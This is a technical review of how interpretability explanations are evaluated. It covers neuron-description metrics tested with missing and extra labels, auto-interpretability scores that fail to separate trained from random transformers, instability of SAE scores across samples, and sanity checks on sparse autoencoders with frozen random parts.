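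| AUPRC | Average precision as a cutoff on the concept labels is lowered and recall rises |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation on inputs with the concept, minus the average on the rest |
| Cosine similarity | Σ aᵢcᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖c‖) |
| Correlation | Cosine similarity after subtracting each list's own average |

These definitions treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron activates. Some studies treat the neuron as a detector of the concept instead, which swaps the names of recall and precision.

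### The pet neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the metrics with pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron activates on the first three, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the correct description is "pet". They calculate recall, precision and IoU for four descriptions. The values in the last two columns can be calculated from the same vectors.

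| Description | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall is perfect for "animal", which is too general, and precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too specific. IoU is perfect only for "pet". The correlation for "animal" is undefined because its concept vector is constant.

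AUC also gives the right answer here, scoring "animal" at 0.5, the same as guessing. But half of these pictures show pets, and few concepts are that common in a real dataset.

### Deleting half the labels or doubling them

The missing labels test imitates a description that is too specific. It keeps each of the concept's labels with a probability of 0.5 and changes the others to 0. The extra labels test imitates a description that is too general. It keeps every true label and gives each remaining input a false one with probability

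m / (n − m),

where m is the number of true labels and n the number of inputs. This adds m false labels on average, so the total doubles.

Oikarinen and colleagues scaled each metric from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passes if the scores of more than 90% of neurons fall by that much in both tests. They used real units from eight settings, including image classifiers, detectors of bird features, and GPT-2 language models. They also simulated ideal neurons, which activate exactly where the concept is present, for concepts that occur in 0.01% to 49.9% of inputs. The table shows the average percentage of neurons whose score fell.

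| Metric | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, ideal neurons | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.41 | 100 | 99.92 | 100 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.45 | 100 | 99.26 | 100 |
| AUPRC | 95.61 | 100 | 99.46 | 100 |
| F1 | 93.68 | 100 | 99.82 | 100 |
| IoU | 93.62 | 100 | 99.81 | 100 |
| Recall | 98.66 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUC | 94.96 | 100 | 59.18 | 60.00 |
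| Correlation on top-and-random samples | 87.83 | 100 | 60.26 | 43.64 |
| Precision | 45.73 | 0.00 | 99.81 | 100 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.81 | 60.00 | 99.34 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 23.79 | 60.00 | 70.37 | 69.68 |

The first five metrics pass. Recall never falls under the extra labels test, because adding labels can't reduce the share of active inputs that are labeled.

Precision's 45.73% is about what chance would produce. Deleting labels at random leaves precision the same on average, but any one deletion raises it slightly for some neurons and lowers it slightly for others. A metric that doesn't respond to missing labels can therefore still fall on nearly half of the neurons. On the ideal neurons, where every labeled input activates the neuron, precision stays at exactly 1, so the figure is zero.

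### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Take an ideal neuron that is active on a fraction p of the inputs. With the correct labels, TP = p, TN = 1 − p, and every metric in the table below equals 1. Doubling the labels puts false ones on another fraction p of the inputs, so that

TP = p, FP = p, FN = 0, TN = 1 − 2p.

Accuracy is now p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − p, so it has fallen only by p. IoU is p/(p + p) = 0.5, whatever p is. With yes-or-no labels, AUC is the average of recall and the share of inactive inputs without a label, which gives

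½ · [1 + (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(2(1 − p)).

Correlation falls to √((1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p))), which approaches 0.71 as p gets small.

| Share of inputs with the concept | Accuracy | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.944 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.704 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.5 | 0.707 |

The last row is typical of ImageNet, where each class makes up about 0.1% of the images. In a set of 50,000 images, a class has 50 correct labels. Adding 50 false ones makes half the labels wrong, but accuracy is still 99.9% because almost all images neither activate the neuron nor have a label. IoU leaves those images out.

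Accuracy and mean activation difference show the same weakness in the missing labels test. If a fraction p of inputs have the concept, deleting half the labels lowers accuracy by p/2. The average activation stays at 1 on labeled inputs and rises from 0 to about p/2 on unlabeled inputs. When p is small, both metrics therefore hardly change.

The results on real units support this explanation. In the extra labels test, AUC fell for 100% of the units in one network and 90.65% in another on the bird dataset, where each concept occurs in at least 5% of the images. It fell for only 30.23% of the units in the final layer of an ImageNet classifier. Many units, especially sparse autoencoder latents, are rarely active, so a metric that works only for common concepts is of little use for them.

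### Top-and-random sampling

Correlation passes both tests when researchers compute it on the whole dataset, but many evaluations use a small sample. The best-known example is OpenAI's neuron explainer, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) presented in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 writes a description of a neuron in GPT-2 XL and then uses only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on ten text excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random.

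Oikarinen and colleagues tested a larger version, with 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activate the neuron most and 25 random ones. The top inputs of an ideal neuron generally have true labels already, so a false label can lower the score only if it lands on one of the random inputs. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵,

which is 93% for a concept in 10% of the inputs, 22% for one in 1%, and 2.5% for one in 0.1%. In their simulations, the score fell in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of cases. For the rarest of these concepts, it would take about 700 random inputs to have an even chance of including a single false label. The 60.26% on real units is higher than these numbers suggest, probably because the score also varies by chance from one random sample to the next.

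The research group EleutherAI uses a score based on activating examples from across the range of activation strengths and twenty random examples that don't activate the unit. Including weaker activating examples tests whether a description covers them, which can't be tested with the strongest examples alone. But if a description wrongly covers an extra 0.1% of texts, the twenty random examples will include one of those texts only about 2% of the time.

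Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had made a similar calculation for OpenAI's sample of ten excerpts, five of which are random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description is "year 2000 and 2001". If "2001" occurs in a small fraction q of the texts, the chance that it appears in the five random excerpts is about 5q, so the description will usually get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

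They then checked how often high-scoring descriptions were wrong, using a random sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all the neurons OpenAI had described. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron activated. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

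Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. A neuron described as "days of the week" didn't activate on "Thursday" in one test sentence, but did activate on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions held some information, since F1 was zero when Huang and colleagues paired them with random neurons. But OpenAI's score didn't help identify the better ones, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. The comparison covered only descriptions that had already scored 0.8 or more, and one that included low scores might find a positive relationship.

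Random neurons were also a stronger baseline when Huang and colleagues combined them. They trained a linear probe on the 16 neurons whose descriptions were most similar to a given description, and it predicted where the concept was present with an F1 of 0.73. A probe on 16 random neurons scored 0.69. Much of the information about a concept is therefore available from neurons with unrelated descriptions.

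### Neurons whose function is known

A metric can pass both label tests and still rank descriptions badly. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second evaluation on units with a known function, such as the output neuron for "flamingo" in an image classifier. They scored every neuron with every description on a list, more than a million pairs in total, and checked whether correct pairs scored higher than incorrect ones. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), averaged over ten settings. AUPRC is 1 if every correct pair outranks every incorrect pair and close to 0 for guessing.

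| Metric | Success at ranking correct descriptions first |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.8765 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.8666 |
| AUPRC | 0.8406 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.8140 |
| Precision | 0.8039 |
| AUC | 0.7652 |
| Recall | 0.6722 |
| Correlation on top-and-random samples | 0.6606 |

F1 and IoU share a row because they always put descriptions in the same order, since F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU). The metrics that passed the label tests rank highest, but precision is only 0.01 behind F1 and IoU despite failing one of the tests.

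A metric can score almost perfectly with one list of descriptions and poorly with another, which the averages don't show. For an ImageNet classifier with its 1,000 classes as the only descriptions, recall scored 0.9989 and top-and-random correlation 0.9993. These classes don't contain one another, so no description on the list was too general. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories, both as descriptions and as units to describe. Recall fell to 0.0832 and top-and-random correlation to 0.4365, while ordinary correlation was still 0.9399.

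Most of these units are output neurons or were trained to detect a particular concept. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this ranking for hidden neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

### Real categories in place of random labels

Errors in real descriptions aren't random. If someone describes a neuron for golden retrievers as "dogs", the extra labels all fall on other dogs, which may activate the neuron slightly. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test on 1,000 ImageNet neurons, replacing each class with the smallest true category that contains it. For the missing labels test, they used 400 units for broader categories and replaced each category with its largest true subcategory.

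They call the results essentially identical, and every metric was on the same side of the 90% threshold in both tests. But some of the percentages differed a lot. When labels were added, AUC fell on 52.11% of neurons with real categories and 17.47% with random labels. Top-and-random correlation fell on 70.11% and 47.47%, respectively. More scores may have fallen with real categories because a category can contain many times as many images as the class, while the random test only doubles the number of labels.

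They argue that most real mistakes are of one of these two types. The description "cats" is too specific for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and "bird" is too general for a neuron that responds only to flying birds. Many wrong descriptions combine the two errors, such as "grass" for a neuron that responds to dogs wherever they are. A metric that detects each error separately will often detect the combination, but neither test checks this.

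The evaluation itself can also cause missing labels. Some researchers generate images from a description, label those images 1, and label every image in an ordinary dataset 0. If the description is "dog", any dogs in the dataset get the wrong label, even if "dog" is exactly right for the neuron. These missing labels do not reflect the quality of the description, so they should not change its score. Mean activation difference suits this design because it fails the missing labels test, although it still gives too much credit to descriptions that are too specific. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by using generated sentences only for precision and finding the texts for recall separately.

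### Cosine similarity and the choice of threshold

Cosine similarity passed both label tests but failed a test with an irrelevant perturbation. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the neurons in a bird classifier. The descriptions still fit as well as before, because the next layer could cancel the change by adjusting its biases, much as Kindermans and colleagues cancelled a shift in the input. But in the evaluation with known functions, cosine similarity's result for these neurons dropped from 0.8985 to 0.0443, while no other metric changed. When every activation is large, cosine similarity is highest for a concept that is almost always present. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead because it avoids this problem by subtracting the average first.

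The results for some metrics depend on the choice of 0.001 as the threshold. On the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, accuracy fell under extra labels on 99.92% of neurons with a threshold of 0.0001, but on 6.32% with a threshold of 0.01. For ideal neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a stricter definition that doesn't depend on a particular threshold. The score must always fall by at least some fixed amount, however rare the concept is. F1 meets this definition because it always falls by a third, but accuracy doesn't because it falls by p, which shrinks toward zero as the concept gets rarer.

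Averaging over the eight settings also helped some metrics pass. When labels were missing, F1 and IoU fell on only 56.77% of the output neurons of a network trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and AUPRC fell on 84.44%. If Oikarinen and colleagues had required more than 90% in each setting, only correlation and cosine similarity would have passed.

The formula for F1 suggests a reason. If A inputs count as active and C inputs have the concept, deleting half the labels multiplies F1 by about

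(A + C) / (2A + C).

This factor is 2/3 when A and C are equal, as they are for an ideal neuron. If the cutoff for "active" is so strict that C is a hundred times A, the factor is 101/102, and F1 barely changes. The guarantee for ideal neurons therefore doesn't hold for every real neuron, and the results for F1 and IoU depend on where researchers set the cutoff.

Neither label test changes the network, so they can't show whether descriptions of an untrained network would score as well. They also concern only the inputs that activate a unit, not how the unit affects the output. Huang and colleagues tested effects on the output for neurons whose descriptions mentioned concepts such as years. They gave the model prompts like "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its activation for another year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should have changed to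 match. They found little or no such effect for the descriptions they tested.

### The cost of labeling every input

Recall is popular partly because it is cheap to measure. Raters only have to look at the top-activating inputs, whereas correlation needs a label for every input. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that labeling 50,000 images for one neuron and one description costs about $600.

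Rater mistakes can also lower the score of a correct description. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) reported a rater error rate of 13% for five neurons with clear concepts such as lizards. A later version of the study estimated that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images and a neuron activates on exactly those 50. One rater with a 23% error rate would correctly label about 38 of the 50 and wrongly mark roughly 11,500 other images as containing the concept. The correlation between the neuron's activations and the rater's labels would then be about 0.04 instead of 1, even though the description is perfect.

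*Beyond Top Activations* reduces the cost by showing raters only a sample of the images. An inexpensive image model first estimates which images contain the concept. The sample then favors images that are likely to contribute most to the correlation, usually those that activate the neuron strongly and contain the concept. Top-and-random sampling also favors strongly activating inputs, but this method corrects for it by weighting the images. An image that is ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a uniform sample gets a tenth of the weight, so the estimate still refers to the whole dataset. To account for rating mistakes, the researchers combine several ratings of an image with the model's estimate to calculate the probability that the concept is present.

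Together, these steps cut the cost of comparing five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks about 40-fold, from about $90,000 to $2,160. The best method, which was the only one designed to explain the full range of a neuron's activations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Two methods that use large language models to write detailed descriptions did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to these methods' focus on the strongest activations, which makes the descriptions too specific.

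## Automated description scores on untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and on versions of the same transformers with random weights. They report that in many settings, automated descriptions of the SAE latents scored about equally well for the trained and random transformers.

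### Fuzzing and detection

To compute an auto-interpretability score, a researcher first trains an SAE on the activations of one layer. A language model then reads text excerpts that strongly activate one latent and describes what they have in common. Finally, a language model uses this description to judge other excerpts, and the score measures how well it does so. Heap and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write and grade the descriptions.

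There are two common ways to grade a description. In detection, the model reads whole excerpts and decides which activate the latent. In fuzzing, each excerpt has some words marked, and the model decides whether the marks are on the words that activate the latent. If the description is "the word 'vegetables'", the model should accept an excerpt with "vegetables" marked and reject one with "fruits" marked. Both scores are AUCs, so guessing gives 0.5.

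### Five versions of each transformer

Heap and colleagues used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each:

- The trained version is the ordinary model.
- The fully re-randomized version replaces every weight with random noise. The noise for each weight matrix has the same mean and variance as the trained weights, so the overall scale is preserved.
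- The partly re-randomized version does the same but keeps the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input.
- The step-0 version has the weights that Pythia had before any training, which its developers published.
- The control keeps the trained weights but replaces the embedding of every token with fresh noise each time the token appears.

They trained a separate SAE for each version and layer they studied, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions (262,144 in the largest model), and 32 were active at a time. They scored a random sample of 100 latents from each SAE.

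### Scores by layer and model size

The trained and random versions had similar fuzzing and detection scores at every model size, while the control stayed near 0.5. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. In the three smallest models, scores fell from the early layers to the late ones. They did not decline overall in the 1-billion-parameter model, and the trained version's scores fell in the later layers of the largest model.

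Heap and colleagues present the main results as curves, but they also list individual fuzzing scores for 16 randomly chosen latents from each version of the largest model, two from every fourth layer. Each number in the table is an average calculated from eight latents on that list.

| Version | Average score, layers 0–12 | Average score, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 |
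| Partly re-randomized | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 |

In the later layers of this sample, all three random versions score higher than the trained one. Eight latents are too few to establish this ranking, but anyone who used the average score to find the network with more to explain could easily pick a random network.

Two latents from layer 28 show how this happens. One comes from the partly re-randomized model and activates on the "&" sign. The language model described it correctly, and it scored a perfect 1.000. The other comes from the trained model, and its examples are all about the company Procter & Gamble. The language model described it as fragments of words, and it scored 0.713. The trained model's latent is more interesting, but it scored lower because its description left out the company.

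A low score can therefore come from a bad latent or a bad description. For this reason, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* proposes scoring latents without a written description.

Some high scores are also hard to explain. One latent in the fully re-randomized model is described as "Polite expressions of gratitude" and scores 0.946, but its five listed examples all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple". The description may have been based on other examples, or the grading model may have used the repeated letters in the marked words. Tests with random negative examples, as in top-and-random sampling, also rarely include the near misses that would expose a wrong description.

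### Changing the autoencoder instead

On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the model's activations clearly worse than the full-sized ones, but their auto-interpretability scores were similar. Training an SAE on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion lowered the scores slightly in the earliest layers and sharply in later ones. The score can therefore detect a badly undertrained SAE but not one that is far too small. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* takes a related approach, comparing SAEs with random baselines.

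Untrained transformers don't provide a useful null for the loss score, a standard SAE measure. The score measures how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, relative to how much worse it predicts when zeros replace them. A random transformer predicts text very badly in every case, so the comparison is meaningless.

### Why the control scores at chance

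The control shows that the pipeline doesn't give high scores to everything. Each word gets a different random embedding every time it appears, so the network receives no information about which words are in the text. Its latents can only respond to the noise, so no description of the text can predict when they will activate.

The fully re-randomized version also has random embeddings, but each token keeps the same one throughout, which is enough for a high score. The control has trained weights but lacks this consistency, and it scores at chance. The score therefore responds to whether latents follow token identity, which depends on the input and needs no training.

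The control is also easy to outscore. Heap and colleagues often describe the random versions as more similar to the trained model than to the control, but a score of 0.70 would also fit that description when the trained model scores 0.85 and the control 0.50. The individual scores are stronger evidence because the random versions score about as high as the trained model.

An untrained transformer can easily carry a token's identity to its last layer. Its residual stream is a running total that starts with the token's embedding. Each layer adds its output, so part of the embedding remains. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with 262,144 latents has room for several latents per token. The description "activates on this token" is also the easiest kind to write and check.

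### Token entropy

To find a difference that the scores miss, Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each latent. They took the excerpts that activate a latent most and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that falls on each token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ.

It is zero if the latent activates on a single token, and log 4 if its activation is spread evenly over four.

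Entropy, which is 0 for a single token, rises from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things than single words. It stays low in the random versions. This pattern appears in the same 16 latents per version.

| Version | Average entropy, layers 0–12 | Average entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.11 | 0.07 |
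| Partly re-randomized | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Entropy differs little between the trained model and the random ones in the early layers, but the difference is large in the later layers. The early-layer result fits *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which analyzed 3.5 million latents from five models and found that latents for a single vocabulary item are concentrated in layer 0.

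Entropy can't replace the score, however, because the control has high entropy throughout, since latents that respond to noise activate on all sorts of tokens. High entropy combined with a high score is more informative, because it means that a latent activates on many different tokens and a description still predicts when. For example, one trained latent in layer 16 activates on numbers used in addresses and similar references, with an entropy of 0.414 and a score of 0.957.

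Of the 16 listed latents from the trained model, four have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.8. None of the 48 from the random versions or the 16 from the control do. These cutoffs are only illustrative, but the plots of larger samples show the same pattern. In the random versions, latents that respond to more tokens tend to score worse, whereas the trained model has some latents that respond to many tokens and score well. Averaging the scores over all latents hides this group.

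Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary, and activation on many different tokens is only a rough sign that a latent represents something abstract. Entropy would be low both for a latent that activates on every "blind" and for one that activates on "blind" only when it refers to a research method, although the second requires the network to use the context.

### Two explanations based on superposition

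An SAE can only find separate latents if the activations have a suitable structure, which researchers call superposition. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, which is possible as long as only a few features are active at a time. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network might appear to have this structure because text may already have it and random layers preserve it, or because random layers may create it.

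The first explanation follows from a short calculation. Suppose the input to a layer is

x = Dz + ε,

where z is a long list of features that are mostly close to zero, D squeezes them into fewer dimensions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε,

which has the same form. The same few features are active, but they now point in the directions given by WD instead of D. An SAE can learn these directions as well as the old ones, and it makes no difference whether W is trained or random.

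Real layers also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a small, random two-layer network. They generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with five features active on average, and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. They trained SAEs on both, before and after passing them through the network, and measured how few active latents the SAEs needed to reach a given reconstruction accuracy.

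On the network's inputs, the SAEs needed far fewer active latents for the structured data than for the noise. On its outputs, the difference was much smaller and the activations were fairly sparse for both, so the random network had made the noise look structured. The researchers found a similar effect with GloVe word vectors. These results support the second explanation, but the researchers leave open which of the two matters more in transformers.

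The control in the main experiment suggests that the two explanations apply to different scores. Structure created from noise can help an SAE reconstruct activations from a few latents, but it can't help a language model describe those latents in terms of the text. To get a high description score, a latent must be linked to particular tokens, and that link comes from the input. However, the control's layers were trained, whereas those in the small experiment were random.

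### Earlier tests and a defence of the score

Others had already compared SAEs on trained and random networks and found clear differences. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in a one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or a period. Other latents responded to parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, but the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the text alone provides. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues also found a difference, using transformers trained on chess games.

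The Anthropic researchers' results are compatible with those of Heap and colleagues. Both groups found that random networks produce many single-token latents, and that trained networks also produce more complex ones. Heap and colleagues also found that the average score doesn't reflect this difference, even in much larger models. In chess, a score can be based on the position of the pieces, which a single move in the record of a game doesn't reveal, so a latent that only recognizes tokens would score badly.

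One can also defend the score on the grounds that a random transformer does pass on the identity of its tokens. A latent that activates on "vegetables" then reflects a real property of that network, and the description "the word 'vegetables'" should score highly. Yona and Greenfeld defended saliency maps in a similar way.

The defence works if the score is only supposed to measure how well a description predicts activations, but not if researchers offer the score as evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned, because the same evidence is available for a model that learned nothing. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more.

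### Scores that change with the sample

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested irrelevant perturbations by scoring the same latents several times while changing one part of the pipeline. They used about 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed:

- the collection of text, or corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub)
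- the random draw of examples from the same corpus
- the language model that writes the description
- the wording of the description, with the meaning unchanged.

The scores tested were fuzzing, detection, simulation and purity. Simulation is the correlation score of Bills and colleagues. Purity measures whether a latent's highest activations fall on examples of the described concept.

Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation,

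ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between is the variance between latents and σ²_within is the variance between repeated scores of the same latent. It is 1 if every latent gets the same score each time. The researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
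|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

When new examples are drawn from the same corpus, the scores of individual latents are almost unrelated to their earlier scores. Estimates slightly below zero mean that repeated scores of one latent differed about as much as scores of different latents. Fuzzing is unreliable in every row, and its scores depend even on how the description is worded. Detection is the most stable overall, but it is also unreliable when the corpus or the draw changes.

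A latent for legal language may deserve a different score on Wikipedia than on computer code, so some change between corpora is reasonable. But the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both broad collections of text. Two random lists of ten latents out of 250 would share 0.4 latents on average. The ten highest-scoring latents on the Pile and on C4 overlapped 0.68 times as much as chance would predict, so someone picking the "most interpretable" latents for further study would pick a different set on each corpus. Rewording the descriptions changed these lists much less. For simulation and detection on Apertus-8B, the overlap after rewording was about 43 times the chance level.

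Averaging over many latents hides much of this instability. On Pythia-160M, average detection scores ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora, though average simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. The comparison between trained and random transformers is more reliable than the table might suggest, because it uses averages and puts every version through the same pipeline. Comparing averages from different papers is riskier if the papers used different text.

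van der Ben and colleagues also found that these pipeline choices account for more of the variance than the design of the SAE. On Pythia-160M, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and the SAE's design for less than 7%. This is a warning against using small differences in score to rank designs, but it doesn't show that the scores are insensitive to design. The designs may really be about equally interpretable, and no one has an independent measure to check.

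They recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws before comparing SAEs, and checking the ICC and the overlap between the highest-scoring latents. Comparing descriptions isn't a substitute, because the descriptions stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot.

### Answering without the activations

Some methods skip latents and have a language model describe a network's activations directly in words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call the language model the verbalizer and the network the target. They ask whether the usual benchmarks measure anything about the target beyond its input text.

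The researchers tested two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes copies one token's activation from the target model into the verbalizer while the verbalizer processes a question. LIT copies the activations of all tokens from a layer and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them. The benchmark questions are about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the target's input. As a control, the researchers removed the activations and gave the verbalizer the input text with the question. The table shows average accuracy over six types of fact when the target and verbalizer are copies of the same model.

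| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Removing the activations didn't lower the score. A model that has learned the currency of the United States can answer from the text's mention of the United States alone, so a high score isn't evidence that the method revealed what the target has learned.

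LIT never receives the input text, but it could recover the text from the activations. Li and colleagues checked this by training another model to reconstruct the text from the activations of layer 15. An ordinary Llama model that received only the reconstructed text and the question had an average accuracy of 0.64, the same as LIT. Reconstructing the text and answering from it is therefore enough to reach LIT's score, though this doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

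They then built PersonaQA, a benchmark about invented people, and taught the facts to the target but not to the verbalizer. In one version, each person's name hinted at the answers, as a name typical of a country would. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and this fell to 3%. In a third, the answers were also invented, and both methods scored zero on all six questions.

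The zeros don't show whether the methods can read the target's knowledge, because an invented answer may be hard for the verbalizer to produce and the copied activations may not contain that answer. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe on the activations was right only 18 to 38% of the time, not far above guessing.

The follow-up also included a more direct test, in which the researchers taught the verbalizer the invented facts and compared a target that had learned them with one that hadn't. If the methods describe the target, accuracy should fall to chance for the target that hadn't learned the facts. The table shows averages over the six questions.

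| Method | Target learned the facts | Target never learned them |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Accuracy was low in both cases, and guessing one of ten answers succeeds at least a tenth of the time. Patchscopes has an advantage because it produces one answer per verbalizer layer and counts as correct if any of them is right. Neither method did worse when the target didn't contain the facts, so the correct answers probably came from information in the verbalizer or from guessing.

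## Sparse autoencoder benchmarks with frozen random parts

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and trained the whole sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and froze part of the SAE at random values. Researchers often treat high benchmark scores as evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses. If that is right, an SAE that can't learn those features should score much lower.

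SAEs with frozen random parts scored close to ordinary SAEs on three benchmarks: 0.87 compared with 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing. But the probing and editing scores come from SAEs frozen in different ways, and each kind did clearly worse on the other benchmark.

### The encoder, the decoder and the three baselines

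An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of latent activations,

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc),

and the decoder rebuilds x from the list:

x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b_dec.

W_enc is a matrix of weights, b_enc and b_dec are biases, and f sets most entries of z to zero. Each latent has an encoder vector, which is one row of W_enc and determines when the latent is active. It also has a decoder vector dⱼ, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The original training method minimizes the average of

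‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the second term penalizes activity and λ sets the size of the penalty. Newer designs build the sparsity into f. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

Korznikov and colleagues trained three damaged versions of each SAE as baselines:

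- The frozen decoder keeps its random decoder vectors throughout training, and only the encoder and the biases learn.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder vectors, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random decoder vectors and can turn them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a limit of 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

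The idea for the soft-frozen version came from watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, most of its decoder vectors had barely moved, but it already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end. The researchers suspected that SAEs get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions.

### A synthetic test with known features

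Before damaging any SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues tested ordinary ones on artificial data for which they knew the correct features. They drew 3,200 random directions fᵢ in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activations

x = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢfᵢ,

where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents with 20 active, which matched the data exactly. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

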